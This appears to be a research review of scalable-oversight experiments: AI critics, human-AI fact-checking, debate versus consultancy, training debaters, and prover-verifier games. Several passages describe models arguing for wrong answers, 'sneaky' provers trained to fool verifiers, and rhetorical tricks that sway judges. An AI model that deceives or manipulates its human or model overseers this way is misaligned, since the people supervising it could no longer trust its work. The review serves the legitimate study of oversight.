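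The researchers suspect that the comparison was uneven. They had to generate many solutions to get correct ones for such hard problems, whereas the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so the result does not show that CriticGPT at its best would fail. Still, more complete critiques evidently do not guarantee better choices between answers, and RLHF depends on those choices.

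### Dividing the work at Google DeepMind

In a fact-checking study of 1,918 sentences, Jain and colleagues tested who should judge a sentence and what help a human judge should see. Three specially trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the researchers took the majority view as the truth. The Prolific participants were less specialised than the fact-checkers.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

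The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unaided people on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI's score.) If developers had to choose one or the other, they would choose the AI. But when its confidence was 62% or lower, which happened on 280 sentences, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. This is why Jain and colleagues gave only these 280 to people, whose majority vote then replaced the AI's verdict:

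| Sentences | Number | Correct with AI alone | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more confident | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513, judged by the AI |
| AI less confident | 280 | 169 | 200, judged by people |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

People improved the result by about 31 sentences. This may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement. The arrangement also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. That was true on the whole, but the table implies that 125 of its 236 mistakes were in the more confident group, which no person would check under this division of work.

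#### Which kind of help people should see

Jain and colleagues next gave people the AI's help on the sentences it was unsure about. They compared an unaided group with nine groups that each received a different kind of help. Each person was in only one group, and the groups had about 72 people on average. Some groups saw everything the AI had produced, including its verdict and confidence. Others saw only parts of it, such as the search results and the quotations the AI had selected.

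The results depended heavily on whether the AI's verdict was correct, both when the verdict was hidden and when it was visible. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is calculated from the AI's accuracy and the other figures in the same row.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
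| The same with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The reasoning and verdict gave people the most help when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit, and adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent it. People who saw only the verdict and the confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, even though the score was meant to help them judge when to be careful and they had read warnings that the information could be misleading.

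People who saw only the quotations still had to reach their own conclusion. A quotation can be useful even if the AI misunderstood it, which may be why this group did no worse than unaided people when the AI's verdict was wrong.

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the help would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. In this experiment it was right 60.5% of the time, which is not far above that threshold.

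Paying people more did not solve the problem. In a further experiment, people who reached 80% accuracy earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Unaided people did better with the bonus on sentences the AI had got wrong, which suggests they tried harder. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people with the same bonus. Every kind of help also made people slower.

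#### Why practice complicates the best result

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings and took majority votes again to test whether the quotations would improve the combined system. People with search results and quotations were right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Replacing 71.3% with this figure in the earlier sum raises the total to about 91%, and the researchers report 91.3%.

The comparison between 89.3% and 91.3% doesn't isolate the effect of the help. The unaided ratings came from the first round, but the researchers invited everyone from the earlier rounds to give the aided ratings, so many of these people had probably had practice. The experiment with separate groups was a fairer test, and in it the quotations raised accuracy. However, quotations were the only one of nine kinds of help to show a significant overall benefit, which makes the result less convincing. If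 none of the nine had worked and the tests were independent, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one difference this large.

A third round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individuals from the same pool, working unaided, were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that individuals with quotations scored in the second round's follow-up. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

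Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people still worked. The whole system reached 90.3% with these more experienced people's unaided votes, compared with 90.5% when they had quotations. The evidence for dividing the work between people and the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for any kind of help that Jain and colleagues tested. Some of the apparent improvement from practice may have arisen because better raters were more likely to return, but even so, help that works for one group may be useless or harmful for another.

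### How this compares with other research

The same pattern appears outside fact-checking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in fields from medicine to image recognition. It expressed the results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples.

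People with AI did clearly better than people alone ($g = 0.64$). If scores followed a bell curve, the average aided person would score higher than about 74% of unaided people. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$). The result of this second comparison depended mainly on which of them was stronger to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$).

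One of the experiments they discuss shows both effects with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate each time:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion and when to follow the AI's. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling an AI, and will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

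Most of the rater experiments fit this explanation. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding bugs, and their help did not make its critiques more complete. Google DeepMind's AI was better than people across all the sentences, and people did better relative to it only on cases the researchers had selected as harder for the AI. The experiment by Bowman and colleagues is an exception, since the model was better than unaided participants on both tasks, but participants using the model did best. They could question the model at length and start again when they doubted it, which may have helped, but the experiment had very few participants.

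More recent work on generative AI shows the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis, and combine their results. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

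Dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures, consistent with Jain and colleagues' findings. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis found no clear effect. Crowdworkers, like the people in Google DeepMind's study, tended to gain less from AI than other participants.

These patterns do not establish what caused the differences, and they are weak evidence about any particular rating task because the experiments measured outcomes ranging from speed to creativity. The AI agents may also have missed papers or copied numbers wrongly. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

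If only accuracy mattered, the comparison with AI alone would often be a reason to leave people out. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that comparing aided people with unaided people makes sense when full automation is unsafe or when the AI does not share human values. Supervising AI is such a case, because developers want a person there partly in case the AI judge is wrong.

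In Google DeepMind's experiment, showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised overall accuracy on the uncertain sentences by 2.5 percentage points but made people much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A developer who looked only at average accuracy might miss this and keep that help. For an independent check on the AI, it would be better to show people the quotations instead, or to give them no help.

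## Whether debate helps judges more than a single critique

A judge who relies too much on one AI helper, as people did with Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant, might do better if a second model argued against the first.

Most experiments compare debate with a single advocate, which argues for an answer, rather than with a single critic like CriticGPT, which looks for flaws in one. Debate has usually helped judges more than an advocate has, most clearly when the judge could not see the evidence. The most direct comparison with a single critique found no measurable benefit from continuing the argument after the critique.

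### The usual comparison

Researchers call the lone advocate a consultant, and the arrangement consultancy. The consultant argues for one of two possible answers. The judge can usually ask it questions, but hears from no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. They assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, without telling the judge which, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time.

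Requiring the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because a model that knows the right answer would normally give it. One side in a debate must also defend a wrong answer, but the judge always hears the other side defend the right one. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from a rule that no developer would impose on a real assistant. A fairer comparison is with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

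There is still reason to test the worst case, because nobody knows in advance which of a model's answers are wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of an AI model already has the structure of consultancy, since a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

People may not be good at telling when a model is arguing for something false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models talked with people and tried to persuade them of true and false claims. When people had little confidence in their own answer, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the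 answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Debates about short stories

Several of the debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The experimenters keep two options for each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

#### When judges could look at the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 writers argue for one option or the other in up to 500 characters and pick one to three short extracts as evidence. 194 crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the full story to choose the correct option. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, with both sides' extracts, or with both the extracts and the arguments.

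The workers did best with just the extracts. The arguments had no clear effect, and a quarter of the workers said in a survey afterwards that they had mistrusted them. Similarly, Jain and colleagues later found that their fact-checking assistant's quotations were more useful to people than its reasoning.

One possible reason was that the writers had worked independently, so neither side had answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues hired ten professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges, who had all done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement.

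| What judges saw with the story | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the opening round | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Those extracts and the opening arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Extracts from both rounds | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Extracts and arguments from both rounds | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of these differences was significant. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges more often declined to answer, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

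#### When judges could not see the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. The debaters could read all of it and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost a small part of their score for each extra round. The 19 participants acted as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team.

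Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. These results are encouraging, though the difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04). The consultancies also began several months after the debates, by which time the group of participants had changed somewhat.

The judges' mistakes suggest that the opponent helped by supplying evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest side can quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, a problem that more skilled debaters might avoid.

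These figures also make it possible to estimate how much the forced lying mattered. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right 60% of the time against them. For the overall figure to be 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. Suppose a consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 90% of the time. If judges behaved the same way, they would be right in

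$$0.9 \times 88\% + 0.1 \times 60\% \approx 85\%$$

of cases, about the same as with debate. The two methods break even when the consultant is right about 86% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people who knew that a consultant was usually right would trust it more, including when it was wrong. But it means that the ten-point gap between 84% and 74% does not tell a developer how much an opponent would add to an assistant that is usually right.

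With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

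#### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a separate model call selected the most persuasive one. The judges again had no access to the story apart from verified quotations.

| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
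|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results come from 21 judges, selected from 30 for agreeing with each other and explaining their decisions well. The judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. In debates where the judge took no part until the end, keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

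Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were, by changing the model or the number of versions of each argument it could choose from. More persuasive debaters made a model judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Advocates of debate hope for this pattern, since it implies that supervision would improve as the debaters did. But Khan and colleagues warn that their models had been trained with RLHF, which tends to make models honest, and that deceptive models might behave differently.

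The comparison for model judges also has a flaw, which Julian Michael, the lead author of the earlier study, described in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Under the 50/50 rule, such a judge would be right about half the time however good the consultant was, so the 54% may reflect the judge's gullibility more than any weakness of consultancy. In follow-up work, Michael and his colleagues trained a judge with more realistic confidence, and stronger debaters still made it more accurate.

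### Finding evidence or testing reasoning

Debate helped most in the studies where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so the debaters may have helped by finding evidence rather than by arguing. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain meant to sink his ship. Alice quotes him ordering the crew to open the valves. Bob quotes the next page, where the captain learns with horror that they were not the fuel valves. A judge without the story needs Bob to find that passage, but hardly needs him to argue. A judge asked whether a long program is correct, by contrast, would have all the evidence from the start but might still be unable to follow it.

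Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used judges that were weaker language models than the debaters. The tasks included reading comprehension, with the article hidden from the judge, and mathematics, code and logic, with no hidden article. Debate did better than consultancy when the consultant was assigned its answer. On tasks without a hidden article, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. On the reading tasks, judges did worse with debate than when they could read the article themselves.

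Kenton and colleagues also let the main speaker choose which answer to defend. Judges were then less likely to accept a wrong answer in debate than in consultancy. An opponent can therefore be useful even when nobody assigns the consultant a wrong answer to defend, although the judge may do about as well answering the question without debate or consultancy.

The search explanation also fits the story experiments. Parrish and colleagues gave judges the story and found no benefit from debate, whereas Michael and colleagues hid the story and found a benefit. But the studies differed in other ways. Parrish's judges could not ask questions, and many were crowdworkers who answered in under a minute.

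Debate's advantage can't come just from showing the judge more text. In the study by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters. Debate seems to help because someone with an interest in the opposite answer chooses part of the evidence. That benefit would carry over to a person supervising an AI system that has read thousands of documents. The study is weaker evidence about whether debate helps people judge work they could read in full without understanding it.

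Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate's benefit also depends on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could make up a different version of the story.

Researchers recognized early on that they needed harder tests. In his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman proposed moving to GPQA, a set of questions written by scientists with doctoral-level training. Capable people from other fields struggle to answer these questions even with a search engine. He thought full demonstrations with AI debaters would have to wait for better models. Kenton and colleagues later included GPQA in their tests and, according to Michael's talk, got no positive result on it.

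### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to tasks where the judge can see everything, but changed the roles. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a problem. Another copy of it, the critic, reads the answer and decides whether to agree. Both then make their case, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. Neither model has to argue for an answer it would reject, which removes the main objection to the earlier comparisons.

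The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution if it matched the answer exactly.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy rewards a judge that approves everything. The $F_1$ score for a verdict such as "wrong" is

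$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

where precision is the share of answers the judge called wrong that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge caught. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "right" and "wrong". If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only about 43%.

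The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points. Its last two columns show how often a correct verdict came after the judge had checked the answer for itself, for example by working through it step by step.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
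| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better at consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 more reliable, so the gains on the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

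On those three pairs, debate made the judge 7–10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer, without making it much more likely to reject a right one. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain, at least on code. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic improved the larger Qwen pair's result by an insignificant 2.1 points and made the smaller pair's 5.6 points worse.

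#### When the critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony. If a critic claims that the `/safedir` function will open a file in `/safedir_old`, a judge that checks will follow that path through the code, while one that treats the claim as testimony might just note that the two sides disagree and side with the more confident one.

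Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. At telling right answers from wrong ones, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better than its judge. In those pairs, the judge also checked less once it had a critic, which resembles over-reliance in people.

The results did not fit a more familiar explanation, that judging an answer is no easier than producing one. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging than producing. It solved 60–74% of the problems and judged solutions correctly 76–91% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of judging, because a yes-or-no verdict is easier to guess. But even if evaluation is easier than production, as Leike and colleagues assume, debate can help only if the critic knows something the judge does not.

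Elasky and colleagues found further evidence of this when they replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with a model as strong as the critic. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5%, while its score after debate barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.7%. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3 because the new judge could find most of the errors without help.

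On the successful pairs, judges that heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic, in effect adopting its opinion. This works well when the critic is honest, but then a developer could get almost the same labels by asking the critic directly. The judge would be worth using if it could catch a critic trying to mislead it, which these experiments did not test.

Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish the rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the results cannot show whether one matters more. Two of the three successful pairs worked on puzzles, while both unsuccessful pairs worked on code, so the difference may also be due to the task or the models' general ability. On the unsuccessful pairs, the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3–5 points. Every judge was a model, and a person might check a critic's claims more carefully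 than gpt-oss-20B did, or be less able to follow them.

#### What the replies add

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version, in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening message. This is essentially the setup McAleese and colleagues tested with CriticGPT, except that here the judge was a model. On the three pairs where debate helped, the judge did as well with that single critique as with the full debate, and reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 84.6% with the critique alone and 83.3% with the full debate.

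Earlier experiments had provided some evidence of this. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they read a finished transcript. Arnesen and colleagues found that a model judge was as accurate after one round of debate as after two (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

Arnesen and colleagues also tried what they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads one argument for each answer but neither side replies to the other:

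| Method | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides. On the harder ones, debate was 3.7 points ahead of double consultancy, so the debaters' replies to each other may have helped a little.

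However, Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. This suggests that another round might have corrected some of those verdicts, although nobody reran the debates to test this.

The proposers may also have had few false criticisms to correct in their replies. When the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study made mistakes, they mostly agreed with a wrong answer and seldom invented a flaw in a right one. CriticGPT invented bugs fairly often, and a critic rewarded for sounding convincing might do so more. The proposer's reply could matter much more with such critics. Replies may also help during training in ways that do not show up when a judge reads a finished debate.

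For a developer choosing how to help judges today, one independent critique looks like a better use of money than a debate, if the critic is honest and knows more than the judge.

### What sways human judges

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that a judge's own biases might decide a debate. Bowman raised the same concern in his 2023 slides, asking whether human judges have important blind spots that training cannot remove. The story experiments could not test this concern, because the judges had never read the stories and had no opinion to defend.

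In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had views, after reading arguments by models. These judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate. Debate did better than consultancy for both human and model judges, which suggests that an opponent can still help when the subject is contentious.

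Model judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that such models may be better than people at detecting weak factual arguments. The comparison is not entirely even, because the debaters knew the model judges' personas and could adapt to them, whereas the human judges read general arguments. When the debaters did not know the persona, the model judges still reached 77.3%.

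#### An experiment with rhetorical tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win votes by style. They had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each debate had two turns to set the scene, two for accusations and two for rebuttals.

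The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

- Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first.
- A preference for longer arguments.
- A preference for technical or legal-sounding language.
- A failure to notice logical fallacies, such as false dilemmas.

They applied each of these to the truthful side in some debates and to the mistaken side in others. This gave 64 altered debates in addition to the 4 originals. The 369 participants were recruited online. Each read one debate, chose a suspect, and earned a bonus if they were right.

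On average, the tricks moved judgements towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59%. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was significant alone, since only a fraction of participants saw each trick.

An effect of this size would matter in training, because a debater could earn more reward by padding its speeches than by improving its case. However, the experiment probably overstates how well these tricks would work for an ordinary debater. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none of them the other way. More importantly, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or object to the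 jargon. This removed much of the protection that debate is supposed to offer. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it cannot show whether people are easier to manipulate with or without an opponent.

Only 30% of participants correctly named the manipulated side, and they were less likely than the others to have voted for it (48% compared with 63%). But participants named a side after giving their verdict, and some may have called it biased because they had already rejected it. The difference therefore doesn't show that warning judges about rhetorical tricks would protect them.

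Speaking order seemed to have an even larger effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so some of the difference may be because the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier to solve.

Averaging those two figures gives about 52%, hardly better than guessing, even though the debaters had read the stories and the judges had not. A similar setup in the QuALITY experiments produced 84% and 88%. The most likely reason for the difference is that one quotation can often settle a question about what happens in a story, while these debaters mostly agreed on the facts and argued over what the facts meant. Participants who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts had picked the culprit 77% of the time,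 compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons.

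## Whether better judging produces better-trained models

Recursive reward modelling and debate are both ways of training a model, but most of the experiments on critics and debaters measure only how often the judge is right. They don't test whether a model trained on the judge's verdicts would do better work. Julian Michael described this gap in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying that researchers had shown supervisors could become more accurate, but that they wanted to train more accurate models.

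### Two training runs that differ only in the help

An experiment to close the gap could work as follows:

1. Researchers take one starting model, one set of prompts and one pool of raters.
2. They assign half the raters at random to compare answers unaided. The other half compare answers to the same prompts with a critic's comments in view.
3. They fit one reward model to each set of comparisons, and train a copy of the starting model against each.
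4. Hidden tests, or experts who took no part in the rating, score the two finished models.

The raters can't do the final scoring, because they would approve any error the model had learned to hide from them. Raters with and without AI assistance should also get the same number of paid hours, since assistance often slows people down.

McAleese and colleagues called this kind of comparison the ideal evaluation of a critic. Using it to find the best balance between missed bugs and false alarms would take a separate round of data collection and training at each setting, which they called "prohibitively expensive". At about 50 minutes per review, 10,000 reviews would take more than 8,000 hours. Five runs of that size, one unaided and four with different critic settings, would take more than 40,000 hours, about twice the human feedback that went into InstructGPT. Comparing two answers should be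 quicker than writing a review, but the total would still be large.

An invented example shows how the new, consistent biases that they feared from a critic could outweigh its benefits. Suppose a model starts out writing a right and a wrong program equally often, and unaided raters prefer the right one 60% of the time on every problem. With a critic, they prefer it 90% of the time on nine problems out of ten. On the tenth, the critic always makes the same false complaint about the right program, and only 30% of raters overrule it. The aided raters are right 84% of the time on average, so any study of judging would favour the critic. The table shows how often the trained model would be right under the idealised formula from the first section, where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high reward:

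| Training pressure | Trained on unaided ratings | Trained on aided ratings |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 84% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 88% | 90% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 98% | 90% |

A model trained hard on the unaided ratings writes the right program almost every time, even though the raters prefer it only slightly. A model trained on the aided ratings can't get more than 90% of problems right, because it learns to always write the wrong program for one kind of problem in ten.

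A small improvement in judging can also produce a much larger improvement in the trained model. At $\beta = 10$, help that raises raters' accuracy on a problem from 45% to 55% would raise the trained model's accuracy from 12% to 88%. To predict the result of training, researchers therefore need to know which errors most raters share, as well as the raters' average accuracy.

### Debaters trained to win

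Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate and found that this made a judge more accurate. They describe this result as the first of its kind, since a 2023 attempt at Anthropic had produced no significant gain. They first trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The copies then practised debating each other on questions about short stories that the judge could not read.

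The judge in these practice debates was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and Khan.

At each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches. The debate continued from each one to the end, and the judge's final confidence in that debater's side became the speech's reward. The researchers then trained the debater to favour one speech over the other with probability

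$$P(\text{first} \succ \text{second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. If the judge ended up 70% confident after the first speech and 50% after the second, the target was about 80%. A nearly equal pair would have a target close to 50%, so the debater learned more from speeches that clearly changed the result.

On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. The training never used the correct answers, which matters for the original proposal because debate is meant for questions where nobody has an answer key.

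The researchers also trained consultants, which argued without an opponent. These became more convincing too, but the judge became no more accurate. The two kinds of training produced different habits:

- Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before. Trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted text in their second speeches repeated the first.
- Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against (the correlation between their win rates was 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what happened to persuade one particular judge.

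An opponent therefore seems to discourage cheap tricks during training.

However, debate training improved the accuracy of the judge, a model that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. The researchers assigned each debater an answer, so the debaters learned how to argue, not which answer to give. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, each agent chooses its own answer, and developers use those answers after training. Also, one of the two assigned answers was always correct. In real training both could be wrong, and Michael said in his talk that researchers had barely explored how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that still improves the model. He expected competitive results to need the kind of investment that developers already make in RLHF, including a lot of human feedback.

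### Solutions that a small model can check

In an experiment at OpenAI, the trained model did become more accurate, but the researchers had an answer key. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether each solution was correct. Each round had two stages:

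1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers.
2. They trained the prover in two roles, set by its prompt. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier scored highly.

The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, then joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

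The researchers wanted solutions that people could check. When they rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

Training with the verifier avoided this. Contractors judged the final helpful solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and suggest that developers might reduce it by having one model solve the problem freely and a second model turn the result into a readable explanation.

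People took part only in the tests after training. The results show that training against a weak judge model can make solutions easier for people to check, which is useful because human time is expensive. The prover learned to be right from the answer key, and the version trained on the key alone was the most accurate, so the results don't show that correctness came from the weak judge.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for a high score from the verifier, which is closer to what a developer without an answer key would have to do. In each round, they let the prover train until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They used the answer key to label the convincing mistakes and trained the next verifier on them. This generally made later verifiers harder to exploit, but the contractors became no better at judging the solutions. That human test was a pilot with design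 flaws, so its result is weak evidence either way.

The verifier's size mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the provers were weak. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the training for every size, but they suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If so, a developer might not want to use a copy of a model to judge that model's work.

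### Critiques used to train the reward

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these training studies to the missing experiment. It trained several copies of the same model and changed only the reward model.

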